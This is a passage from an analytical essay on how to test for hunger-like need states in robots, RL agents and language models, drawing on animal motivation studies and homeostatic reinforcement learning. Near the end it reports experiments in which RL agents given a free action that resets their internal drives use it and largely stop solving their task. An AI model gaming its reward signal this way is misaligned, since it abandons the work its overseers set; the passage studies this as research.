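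Another check is to drain the battery lower than it ever went in training. Niv, Joel and Dayan suggest in *A normative perspective on motivation* that habits can direct behaviour properly only in the motivational states the animal was in while learning. A need state should grow stronger at the new low, whereas a habit was never trained at that level. This check is weaker than the others because a neural network may happen to extend a habit correctly to new readings.

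An agent that values a full battery for its own sake raises a different problem. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* describes agents of roughly this kind, whose reward consists in meeting bodily needs. The battery level is always relevant to such an agent because a full battery is one of its objectives.

Suppose each percentage point of charge is worth 0.02 deliveries to the robot. Charging the battery from 10 to 90 per cent is then worth 1.6 deliveries. The robot will therefore make a detour to charge with a penalty equal to one delivery, even when it has no deliveries left to make, so it looks hungry in the competition test. At the sorting bench, where neither job changes its charge, it always takes the job with the higher reward, just as the tracking planner does.

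The competition test can still distinguish the simplest version of this robot from one with a need state. If every point of charge is worth the same, a top-up of 20 points is worth 0.4 at any battery level, and the robot won't give up more for it as the shortfall grows. If points are worth more near empty, it will give up more, and only the bench test can distinguish it from a robot with a need state. An agent like this meets part of the definition, because a shortfall affects what it does even when no delivery is at stake, but only where charge is available.

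The agent may also not believe that the level is irrelevant. Say the robot gives the promised battery swap a probability *q* of failing. It then charges if

*q* × *p* × *n* > *c*

With *p* at 0.25 and ten deliveries left, a 5 per cent doubt justifies a detour that loses 0.1 of a delivery, because skipping it would lose 0.125 on average. An experimenter who trusts the technician more than the robot does could mistake this sensible caution for hunger.

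The experimenter can test whether doubt explains the robot's choices by varying *n*, the number of deliveries left. The amount that doubt can justify giving up shrinks in proportion to *n*, so the experimenter can plot the most the robot will give up against *n* and read off the value at *n* = 0. If the robot will give up 0.9 with ten deliveries left and 0.65 with five, the line rises by 0.05 per delivery, which a doubt of 20 per cent would explain. The line meets *n* = 0 at 0.4, and doubt about today's deliveries cannot account for that part. Doubt about tomorrow's deliveries still could, so the robot should first go through many swaps and see that they never fail, which should reduce its caution.

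Even a robot that trusts the swap may read its battery as evidence about the world. If the charge is low by noon, the morning's traffic was probably heavy, which is a good reason to choose different jobs in the afternoon. In *Trust your gut*, Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) show how useful such evidence can be by simulating animals that foraged over 2,000 time steps, roughly a winter. Food alternated between being easy and hard to find, in periods that lasted 100 steps on average. Some animals used the best possible statistical method to estimate the current odds of finding food from every past success and failure. Others relied only on their energy reserves. Survival differed by 0.04 per cent under the standard settings, and by less than 1 per cent under most others, because reserves reflect how much food there has been.

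An experimenter who drains the battery overnight gives the robot misleading evidence about traffic. The remedy, which follows from Everitt and colleagues' result, is to show the robot the traffic directly. The battery level then adds no information about traffic, so a planner that only tracks its battery will stop consulting it.

### The objection that need states are strategies too

Hunger is arguably a strategy, like the robot's charge-seeking, because animals that sought food when they ran short left more offspring. The robot calculates each morning whether it needs charge, while the animal inherits a tendency that natural selection favored. This complicates the contrast assumed so far between an agent that seeks charge as a means to something else and an animal that is simply hungry.

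Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a simulation that illustrates this objection. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises with each time step that it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent learns from a reward that depends on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, and the researchers tried 3,240 versions of that reward to see which led to the highest lifetime fitness.

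The best reward function gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in hungry agents. Water improves fitness only by helping the agent eat, much as charge is useful only for making deliveries, but to the agent thirst is bad in itself. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) replaces the search with simulated births and deaths, in which agents inherit mutated reward functions from their parents, use them to learn, and die of hunger or old age.

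A built-in penalty may be useful when an agent can't plan far enough ahead to work out that it needs water. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) gave a simulated bird limited look-ahead and let it hunt for worms in three corridors. They then added a built-in reward for actions the bird had not tried recently. At intermediate depths, this reward helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of look-ahead. With eight or more steps, which was enough to plan a route to any worm, it gave no benefit. The reward was closer to curiosity than to hunger, but foraging simulations by Higginson and colleagues support a similar view of energy reserves, as a low-computation substitute for working out the odds.

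Together, these results suggest a difference of degree between an agent that recalculates everything on the spot and one that inherits responses shaped by evolution. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rewards in general. They find a continuum in how directly the rewarded behaviour serves evolutionary success, with no hard computational line between doing something for its own sake and doing it for a result.

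The case that a need state differs in kind from a tracked quantity rests on what happens when the strategy stops working. A tracking planner that learns of a free battery swap drops its detours at once. An inherited drive isn't tied to its original purpose in this way. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an automated search to choose built-in drives that helped agents learn tasks in a grid world. The drives rewarded events such as seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door. On one task, agents with the chosen drives had an average success rate of 0.829 during training. Metoyer then trained new agents with the same drives and one extra action, which reset all the drives to zero for free. They averaged 0.136, lower than agents with no built-in drives.

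An agent that cared only about the task would have had no reason to use the reset. The search had selected the drives because they helped the agent succeed, but they kept shaping its behaviour even when they got in the way of success. The learning method was also partly responsible for the failure. According to Metoyer's derivation, these drives can provide no more than a fixed total reward in each episode, so a perfect planner could have collected that total and then solved the task as well.

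The objection is right about where need states come from, and it gives a good reason to treat *w* as a matter of degree, but the tracking planner and the hungry animal still differ. Better planning removes the selection pressure for a built-in thirst penalty, as the experiment with the worm-hunting bird suggests, but it does not remove an existing penalty. An agent that inherits one and then learns to plan further ahead will get better at finding water.

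## Does the state change behaviour in unrelated contexts?

An agent with a built-in penalty for thirst may change its behaviour in many ways when it runs short of water. We can't tell from a list of these changes whether one internal state causes them all or each has its own cause. In the 1950s, the psychologist Neal Miller used experiments on thirsty rats to argue that a single state was responsible.

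### Nine links or six

An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, injecting salt solution or feeding it dry food. The experimenter can then measure thirst by how much water the rat drinks, how often it presses a bar for water, and how much quinine, a bitter substance, must be added to the water to stop it drinking. If each cause acts on each effect separately, a theory of thirst needs 3 × 3 = 9 links. If all the causes act on one middle state, and that state produces all the effects, the theory needs only 3 + 3 = 6. The middle state reduces the number of links only when there are several causes and several effects. With two of each, both theories need four links, and with only one effect, the middle state adds a link.

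Psychologists call a middle state like this an intervening variable. Verplanck and Hayes wrote in 1953 that learning theorists broadly agreed that a drive is one. The experimenter produces the drive by deprivation and measures it through behaviour such as running, bar pressing and eating.

The six-link theory makes a prediction that the nine-link theory does not, so it can be tested rather than preferred only for having fewer links. Suppose that twelve hours without water and a certain dose of salt lead a rat to drink the same amount. If one state controls all three effects, both treatments have put it at the same level, so the rat should also press the bar equally often and put up with equally bitter water. If there are nine separate links, the other two measures need not match.

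The philosopher Elliott Sober describes a related test, which comes from a debate about whether chimpanzees form beliefs about what others are thinking. As Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, explains, data on one stimulus and one response cannot reveal whether a state lies between them, but data on one stimulus and two responses may. If the stimulus *S* acts on the responses *R*₁ and *R*₂ separately, then they are independent of each other once *S* is fixed:

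*P*(*R*₁, *R*₂ | *S*) = *P*(*R*₁ | *S*) × *P*(*R*₂ | *S*)

A shared state that varies from trial to trial can make two responses occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose a rat is very thirsty on half its trials after twelve hours without water, and each response occurs with probability 0.8 when it is very thirsty and 0.2 when it isn't. Each response then occurs on half the trials, so if the two were independent, both would occur on 25 per cent of trials. If thirst is their only link, both occur on 34 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34.

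This test is of little use for a robot whose internal state follows its battery level exactly, because the state can't vary while the level is fixed. An engineer can still test Miller's matching prediction by draining one robot's battery through driving and another's through a resistor overnight, then checking whether the two robots behave alike.

### When the measures disagree

In Miller's experiments the measures tended to rise together, but not at the same rate. As rats went longer without food, the amount they ate levelled off, while their bar pressing and tolerance of quinine kept rising. The measures diverged more after damage to the ventromedial part of the hypothalamus. Miller and two colleagues reported in 1950 that rats with this damage ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, but worked less hard for it and gave up sooner when it tasted bitter. The damage appeared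 to increase hunger when measured by how much the rats ate, but to reduce it by the other measures.

In 1959 the British zoologist Robert Hinde based an objection on such disagreements. He argued that if the measures don't agree, one drive can't be producing them all, and that naming it discourages researchers from looking for the separate mechanisms. A later experiment suggests there may be many such mechanisms. *The Structure of Motivational Manifestations as Measured in the Laboratory Rat* describes running 134 rats through three mazes under various conditions of reward and deprivation for thirst, fear and gregariousness. Factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables behind many correlated measures, produced thirteen factors in each maze. Eight recurred in all three, and the researchers thought four of those eight reflected ability.

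Hinde was right that one number can't summarise everything a rat does about food. But some of the disagreement between measures comes from other limits on behaviour. A rat's stomach holds only so much, so its eating levels off however hungry it is. The matching prediction allows for this. Each measure can rise at its own rate, but two treatments that give the same result on one measure, below its ceiling, should give the same result on the rest. The rats with brain damage don't meet even this weaker requirement. Either hunger involves more than one state, or the damage affected something else that controls eating, such as whatever ends a meal.

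Miller's argument also doesn't separate a need state from a tracked quantity, because all three effects concern water. A tracking planner has a middle state too, its battery reading. Several causes can lower the reading, and the reading can change the robot's route, its speed and how much it will give up for a detour, so six links are preferable to nine for the planner as well. *Snipping or Editing?*, a paper on the chimpanzee debate, points out that both hypotheses Sober compares contain a middle state. Finding one therefore doesn't show what kind of state it is. To show that, the experimenter has to add contexts in which the shortage makes no difference to the agent's objectives, as in the irrelevance form of the tests.

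A need state won't necessarily change behaviour in every unrelated context. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning, the psychologist Clark Hull held that biological need creates a drive that energises eating and drinking, general activity and learned actions alike, but experiments did not support this. Hunger and thirst seem instead to strengthen particular systems of behaviour that evolved to deal with them.

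An influence can also be too broad to indicate a particular need. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts that researchers in the 1960s found that free stimulation through an electrode in a rat's lateral hypothalamus could make it suddenly start eating, drinking, mating or caring for young. The stimulation did not correspond to a shortage of anything in particular. Likewise, a robot whose low battery makes all its choices slightly more erratic may just have an unstable power supply.

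### A new shortage and a familiar lever

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge studied rats that had never been short of salt. In a test cage, a small stick sometimes came out of the wall with a sound, stayed for eight seconds and withdrew. As it withdrew, a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to dread the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two chemicals that bring on the sensation of severe salt deprivation. When the stick next appeared, without the salt water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

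A habit would have kept them away, since they had learned only bad things about the stick. They had also never tasted salt while short of it, so they could not have learned that it was worth having in that state. The new state changed their response to a cue they had never encountered in it.

In Bernard Balleine's experiments on incentive learning, however, a change in hunger did not by itself change how quickly rats pressed a lever for food. *On the origin of the reward function* describes the basic design, in which hungry rats learn to press the lever, and the experimenter later feeds some of them until they are full and keeps the others hungry. Balleine also tried the reverse change, from well fed to hungry. Rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing quickly when full, and rats that had learned while well fed pressed slowly even when hungry. They adjusted their pressing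 only after they had eaten the food in their new state.

Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had found something similar with thirst. Their rats learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then disconnected both and tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although only the lever had ever produced anything to drink. Rats that had already consumed both the sugar water and the pellets while thirsty strongly favoured the lever.

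The most useful detail concerns a flap that Balleine had not meant to study. After pressing the lever, the rats had to push this flap open to reach the food, and their use of it followed their current hunger without any further learning. Full rats pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap, while hungry rats that had learned while well fed rarely pressed the lever but often opened the flap. Hunger was changing one of two actions that the same animal performed a few seconds apart to get the same meal.

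One explanation is that hunger acts directly on things close to the food and reaches earlier steps only through learning. The flap was right next to the food, while the lever was several steps away. In the salt experiment, the spray came the instant the stick withdrew. The flap may also have smelled of food, but a follow-up experiment in 1995 supported the explanation based on distance, because experience of the food in the new state mattered only slightly for actions just before eating and more for earlier ones. The two routes may also differ chemically. Wassum, Ostlund and Balleine (2011) report in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* that motivation from cues and incentive learning depend on dopamine in different ways.

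An experimenter who had watched only the lever would have concluded that the rats weren't hungry. Failing to find an effect in one context is therefore weak evidence against a need state, even when that context involves the resource. The lever result is also hard to reconcile with a competent planner that merely tracks its need for food, because such a planner would press the lever if it needed food and knew that the lever provided it.

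### Is hunger a desire?

Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, argues from incentive learning that hunger is not a desire, because basic drives such as the drive for food influence action differently from desires. A rat with a desire for food would press a lever it knows delivers food. On Butlin's view, hunger works less directly, by changing what the rat finds rewarding. The rat then has to eat the food while hungry to learn what the food is now worth to it.

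Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, takes the opposite view, that hunger is itself a desire to eat. This desire is "underived", meaning that nobody reasons their way to it from a more general desire. Becoming hungry is enough to give a person a reason to eat. A hungry dog eats what is in its bowl without knowing that this will restore its energy. Matthen allows that hunger can fail to produce eating, because a person is too absorbed in a difficult paper to notice it, or notices it but has to examine a doctoral student.

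Matthen traces the disagreement with Butlin to the word "derived". For Matthen, a derived desire is reached by reasoning from a more general desire. Matthen takes Butlin, and the philosopher Tim Schroeder before him, to call a desire derived whenever it arises from a general disposition meeting the right conditions, by whatever process. Schroeder holds that hunger comes from a standing desire in the hypothalamus to keep energy stores level, which would make the return to balance the reward for eating. Matthen finds this implausible because food itself is rewarding well before blood sugar recovers.

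The tracking planner's pursuit of charge is "derived" in exactly Matthen's sense, since the planner calculates it from its pursuit of deliveries. The lever result is harder for Matthen to explain. If hunger alone supplies a reason to eat, a hungry rat that has learned that the lever brings food should press it more. The flap result fits Matthen's account better, since opening the flap is almost part of eating.

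The two views lead to different tests. If Matthen is right, a shortage should affect behaviour as soon as it begins, without new learning, but mostly in choices that bear on eating, because hunger is a desire to eat. On Butlin's view, the experimenter should first let the agent experience the relevant outcomes during the shortage, since its learned actions may not change until then. If a shortage could affect an artificial agent only by altering what it learns, a shortage introduced after the agent's network had stopped changing would not affect its behaviour. Butlin's view also suggests how hunger could affect behaviour in unrelated contexts, because whatever an animal learns while hungry, it learns with a different set of rewards.

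Both philosophers can accept hunger as a need state in the sense used here, because they agree that it changes what the animal pursues, though they disagree about how.

### Two studies of language models

In 2026 two groups of researchers looked for something like motivation in language models and reached conclusions that appear to conflict.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, started from earlier evidence that models choose consistently when asked repeatedly which of two outcomes they prefer. They tested seven models on outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given religion or nationality, saving animals of a given species, and adopting political policies. From each model's choices, they calculated a utility score for every outcome. The scores correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to calculate them.

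They then checked whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes. Altogether they compared 8,400 pairs.

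Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it.

| Compared prompts | How often the work from the first prompt won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging to try hard against no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
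| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the models to try hard reliably improved it in 25. A bigger gap in utility between the two outcomes made no clear difference.

The range for preferred outcomes allows for a very small effect, but nothing close to the effect of urging. The models wrote worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, such as research on biological weapons, so they were not simply ignoring what the sponsor would fund. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, rather than taking them from each model's own ranking.

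*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models behave as if they have motivation. The researchers asked five models, the newest of them Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. When the researchers asked again, the new ratings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the first. Models gave high ratings to explaining computer code and low ratings to counting to a billion. Given two tasks, they tended to choose the one they had rated higher in a separate session. When a model chose the same task twice in a row, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the alternative.

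Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, which another language model judged. The correlation was 0.33 for ratings given before the task and 0.41 for those given afterwards, so ratings account for roughly 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in quality.

Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed the outcome the model could bring about, whereas Nahum and colleagues changed the task when they compared ratings with quality. A model may give counting to a billion a low rating because it can't do it, and then do it badly for the same reason. Some of the study's data support this reading. The researchers also asked for separate ratings of interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. Mastery and fear formed a separate group, which the researchers labelled "able" and which helped to predict overall motivation.

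Sober's test reveals a further problem, because Nahum and colleagues collected the ratings made before a task, the choices and the finished work in separate sessions, with nothing carried over between them. The sessions shared only the model and the wording of the task. A correlation between any two of these measures therefore can't come from a temporary internal state that affected both, as a rat's thirst on a particular afternoon affects both its drinking and its bar pressing. At most, it reflects a fixed tendency to respond to certain tasks in certain ways. To look for a temporary state, the researchers would have to hold the task constant and check whether, within one continuous session, an unusually high rating came before unusually good work.

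Where the two studies overlap, their results are fairly similar. In both, telling a model how hard to try had more reliable effects than offering it something. Nahum and colleagues added short messages to the prompts. Promising a reward of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task, but messages meant to motivate them had mixed effects on how well they did it. A threatened loss of money worked better than a promised gain for every model except Llama. Discouraging messages changed the work most consistently. One told the model there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction, like the urging in the other study but in the opposite direction.

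Neither study tested for a need state, because neither created a need. Hearing about a $1,000 reward doesn't make a model short of money, and the models weren't short of giant pandas either. Both studies measured effects on the right-hand side of Miller's diagram without imposing any deprivation on the left. The results do show that a researcher can't infer a need state from a model's stated preference for more of a resource, since Zhou and Ackerman's models had consistent preferences that didn't improve their work.

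### Predicting the effect in a new context

In a better test, the experimenter creates a real shortage and predicts its effect in advance. Without a prediction, an experimenter who tries twenty unrelated contexts and accepts any result that would arise by chance one time in twenty should expect one false alarm. The experimenter can instead measure the effect of the shortage in a few contexts, work out a rule, and use it to predict the agent's behaviour in contexts where it has never been short of that resource.

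For the delivery robot, the experimenter again guarantees a battery swap and offers pairs of jobs that take equally long. In each pair, one job pays sooner and the other pays slightly more. Suppose that a low battery makes the robot impatient, even about money that it can't spend on charge. A simple rule for this is

log-odds of the sooner-paying job = *u* + *θ* × *s* × *d*

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing a job and the chance of not choosing it. *u* is the robot's leaning toward the job when its battery is full, *s* is the shortage, from 0 for full to 1 for nearly empty, and *d* is how many minutes earlier the job gives its reward. The impatience, *θ*, must be the same in every context.

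The experimenter fits *θ* in two contexts and tests it in a third, the sorting bench, where the robot has only ever worked on a full battery. The training records should confirm this.

| Context | Minutes sooner | Chose sooner pay, full battery | Chose sooner pay, nearly empty | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between parcels | 20 | 50% | 60% | × 1.5 |
| Choosing between customers | 40 | 40% | 60% | × 2.25 |
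| Sorting bench (held out) | 60 | 30% | 59% (predicted) | × 3.375 (predicted) |

Each 20 minutes multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 60 minutes should multiply them by 1.5³, or 3.375. That raises the chance at the bench from 30 per cent to 59 per cent. For a tracking planner, or a robot with separate habits about parcels and customers, the chance should stay at 30 per cent. A result of 45 per cent would mean the shortage had some effect at the bench but the rule was wrong or incomplete.

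The experimenter should include pairs whose rewards arrive at the same time. The rule predicts no change for these, so a shift would suggest a more general disturbance, like the one caused by the electrode that triggered eating at one moment and mating at another. The experimenter can also fit *θ* on batteries drained by driving and test it on batteries drained through a resistor, which again tests Miller's matching prediction.

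Balleine's experiments with rats suggest one more precaution for agents that are still learning. Before the test, the experimenter should give the robot both early and late rewards while its battery is low, without letting it choose between them. The robot then has the experience that the rats needed, but still faces the choice at the bench for the first time. Running the test with and without this step would show whether the shortage affects choices directly or only through learning.

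The fitted rule has an advantage over a theory that gives each context its own link. Sober notes that the number of adjustable parameters in a model is relevant to how accurately it will predict new data. Nine separate links can fit any results from Miller's nine combinations, but they give the experimenter no basis for predicting a tenth. If the experimenter assumes one shared state, they can predict the tenth result and test whether the prediction is wrong.

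For a language-model agent, the resource could be the amount of text it may still produce before its budget runs out. The experimenter should really use up the budget, since writing "almost nothing left" in the prompt may lead the model to imitate how people write about scarcity. Even in a real shortage, the agent often learns of it by reading a number, so a useful control is to show it the same low number as another agent's budget. If its choices shift just as much, the wording is responsible rather than its own shortage. The experimenter could fit the same kind of rule to interventions inside the network, such as steering along the emotion-related directions that affect several behaviours in language models.

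If a low battery also makes the agent favour quick payment in a held-out context, and this preference strengthens with the shortage, it has the breadth that a need state requires, whatever its origin. This result would not prove that the state was there from the start, because a network might first learn to take quick payment when parcels are involved and the battery is low, and then extend that habit to everything else.

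## Does the state switch off when the need is met, and return when it is not?

Suppose a robot starts to favour quick payment when its battery runs low, and still favours it after the battery is recharged. The shortage has changed the robot, but the change is unlike hunger, which ends with a meal and returns some hours later. An experimenter can test for this difference by measuring the same behaviour when the battery is full, drained, recharged and drained again.

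The behaviour has to be one that charge can't help with, since a tracking planner will visit the charger, stop, and visit it again. The choice between two jobs at the sorting bench will do, and the experimenter records how often the robot takes the worse-paid one. A rise after the first draining has several possible causes, which come apart only over the rest of the cycle. With invented figures, they might look like this:

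| Why the robot takes the worse job | Full | Low | Full again | Low again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A need state | 5% | 30% | 6% | 29% |
| A camera lens that gets dirtier all day | 5% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| A lasting lesson from the first shortage | 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Confusion at a reading it had never seen | 5% | 30% | 6% | 7% |

If the robot's choices recover when its battery is filled, neither the lens nor the lesson explains the original change. Ruling out the confusion requires the choices to change again when the battery is drained a second time. The experimenter should also keep another robot at low charge for the same number of hours. If its choices recover too, the passing of time, not the charging, explains the recovery.

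### The signal, the body and the behaviour

A battery is easy to work with because the experimenter can fill it and check that it is full. Animals are harder because drinking doesn't restore the body's water balance immediately. Thirst fades within a minute or so of starting to drink, but the water takes roughly ten minutes or more to dilute the blood. Signals from the mouth, throat and gut reach the brain long before that. An animal that kept drinking until its blood recovered would drink far too much.

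In sham feeding, a tube drains the food an animal swallows before the food reaches its gut. The animal tastes, chews and swallows as usual, but its body gets almost nothing, and it eats far more than a normal meal. So tasting and swallowing food are not enough to end a meal in the normal way.

An experimenter who tests a rat two minutes after it drinks will therefore find that its behaviour has recovered before its body has. Strictly, this breaks the definition of a need state, which should last until the shortfall is gone. It is reasonable to loosen the definition so that a need state can switch off on a good forecast of relief, as long as it comes back when the relief fails to arrive. The "predicted deficit" that Kim and colleagues found in AgRP neurons works this way, falling when a meal is on its way and rising when the mouse loses the meal.

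This suggests an extra step in the cycle, which might be called false relief. The robot docks, the plug clicks and the charging light comes on, but no current flows. A need state may switch off at the click, but it should return while the battery stays low. If it never returns, the state was responding to the click rather than to the battery's charge.

### Thirsty monkeys at work

Satiation is gradual, so it helps to measure it. In *Measuring and modeling the interaction among reward size, delay to reward* (2009), researchers trained macaque monkeys on a simple task, varied the size of the reward and the wait for it, and measured each monkey's satiation by the reward it had already earned. The effects combined multiplicatively. In *Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action*, Hori, Mimura and colleagues (2021) used a similar task and fitted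 an equation to the data.

A monkey starts each trial by touching a bar. A picture then shows whether the reward will be one drop of liquid or several, and whether it will come almost at once or after a delay of 3.3 or 6.9 seconds. When a red spot turns green, the monkey has to let go of the bar between 0.2 and 1 second later. The monkeys had practiced for months, so Hori and colleagues treat an error as a sign that the monkey wasn't motivated enough. After an error, the same offer is repeated so that the monkey can't skip poor offers. Each day's session ends when the monkey will not start another trial.

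The fitted equation for the error rate *E* is

*E* = (1 + *k* × *W*) / (*a* × *R* × *F*), with *F* = e^(−*λ* × *S*)

*R* is the size of the reward, *W* is the wait in seconds, and *S* is the share of the day's total reward the monkey has already had, from 0 to 1. The constants are *k* for how much waiting puts the monkey off, *λ* for how fast the monkey fills up, and *a* for its general level of performance. The equation explained 98 per cent of the variation in error rates averaged over nine monkeys, and an average of 89 per cent for individual monkeys.

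In one monkey, *F* fell by a third over 120 trials. Because the equation divides by *F*, it predicts that the error rate would rise by half, from 10 to 15 per cent on a good offer, say, and from 20 to 30 per cent on a poor one. Roy Wise proposed that motivation works this way, as a state that sets the gain on a cue, and here the effect is measured in animals as they become sated.

In *Is Working More Costly than Waiting in Monkeys?*, Minamimoto, Hori and Richmond (2012) replaced an earlier S-shaped satiation curve with the exponential one because errors rose exponentially in all eight of their monkeys. They could then fit the data with *k* held constant through the session. Thirst made the liquid worth more to these monkeys but apparently did not make them less patient about getting it, which bears on the quick-payment example. A robot that became impatient when its battery was low would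 have a different kind of need state from thirst.

Within a session, these studies only follow monkeys from thirsty to sated, and the monkeys also grow tired and perhaps bored. They worked again on other days, which is a partial reversal, but they had rested too. Giving some monkeys water before they started would separate the effect of satiation from that of fatigue. The reward was also what the monkeys lacked, so an agent that simply values water less once it has plenty would produce the same curve.

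Hori and colleagues also recorded from 150 cells in part of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps turn expected rewards into action. A hundred of the cells responded to the picture, and 27 of those followed the offer's value, which combined its size and the wait. None of the 27 changed detectably as the monkey filled up, so a satiation test on these cells alone would miss the drop in its thirst.

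The comparison covered about 120 successful trials, though, and the three monkeys averaged 493 to 934 trials a day, so most of the satiation came later. Silencing the region gives better evidence. It disrupted the normal pattern of errors across reward sizes and waits, but when the task had no waits, reward size and satiation still had their joint effect. The monkeys' brains seem to factor in satiation outside this region.

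### Reward as a fall in drive

The designer of an artificial agent can build satiation into its reward. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out a rule for this in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Each resource *i* has a level *hᵢ* and an ideal level, or set point, *hᵢ*\*. The agent's "drive" is its distance from the set points:

*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*hᵢ*\* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

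where *H* stands for all the levels together, and *n* and *m* set the shape of the curve. If an outcome changes the levels by *K*, its reward is the fall in drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Take a robot with one resource, and set *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, so that the drive is the shortfall squared. With the battery at 20 per cent the shortfall is 0.8 and the drive is 0.64. A top-up of 20 points cuts the shortfall to 0.6 and the drive to 0.36, so it earns 0.28. The same top-up earns less as the battery fills:

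| Shortfall before | Shortfall after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.2 too full | 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

In the last row, the robot overshoots and loses reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) similarly note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that food has negative value to an animal that is already full. If the battery drains to 20 per cent again, a top-up earns 0.28 again, so the reward follows the whole cycle. The trained agent's behaviour may not, because the reward only shapes its training. To stop seeking charge when full, the agent's policy must receive the battery level, or a proxy for it, as an input.

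Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal estimates *K*, for instance from the taste of what it swallows, without waiting for the effect on its body. That would explain why drinking is rewarding before the blood changes. The estimate can also be wrong, which they argue could explain why animals overeat when food rich in sugar, salt or fat is freely available.

The rule has a useful consequence over a whole episode. Write *D*₀ for the drive at the start and *D*_T for the drive at the end. When the rewards are added up, every drive in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

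(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*_{T−1} − *D*_T) = *D*₀ − *D*_T

Drive can't be negative, so the total reward is at most the starting drive, *D*₀. For the robot that starts at 20 per cent charge, that limit is 0.64. If it charges fully, runs down to 20 per cent and charges fully again, its rewards are 0.64, −0.64 and 0.64, which add up to 0.64, so it gains nothing by running its battery down in order to recharge.

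Because only the start and the end count, a robot that almost ran flat at midday would score as well as one that stayed full. Keramati and Gutkin therefore need the agent to discount, which means giving later rewards less weight. An agent that discounts does best by closing the shortfall early and keeping it closed. The limit survives this change. If each step multiplies the weight by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, the total becomes

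*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*) × (*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + … + *γ*^{T−2}*D*_{T−1}) − *γ*^{T−1}*D*_T

and everything after *D*₀ is still subtracted.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gave agents a way to satisfy their reward signal directly, to test whether a reward with a ceiling is hard to abuse. In an earlier experiment by Metoyer, which used drives chosen by a search, success collapsed after a free reset was added. The new experiment used needs that grow back, and compared the reward the agents earned with the most they could have earned.

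In the first task, DoorKey, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Its three needs are to see new views, to grasp things and to open things. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little every step until something relieves it. Picking up the key, for example, relieves the need to grasp. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent can observe its needs. Its reward is the fall in drive plus a bonus for reaching the goal, which is almost 1 if it gets there quickly.

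Metoyer changed one of the seven available actions, which normally does nothing, so that it set all the needs to zero. Taking this action on the first step gives an immediate reward of 0.75. Metoyer trained 20 agents in each of four settings, starting each agent from a different random start. The settings combined two growth rates with two versions of PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Only one version rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

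| Growth of each need per step | Rescaling | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Altogether, agents with the reset solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, which involved a key, a locked door and a ball, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

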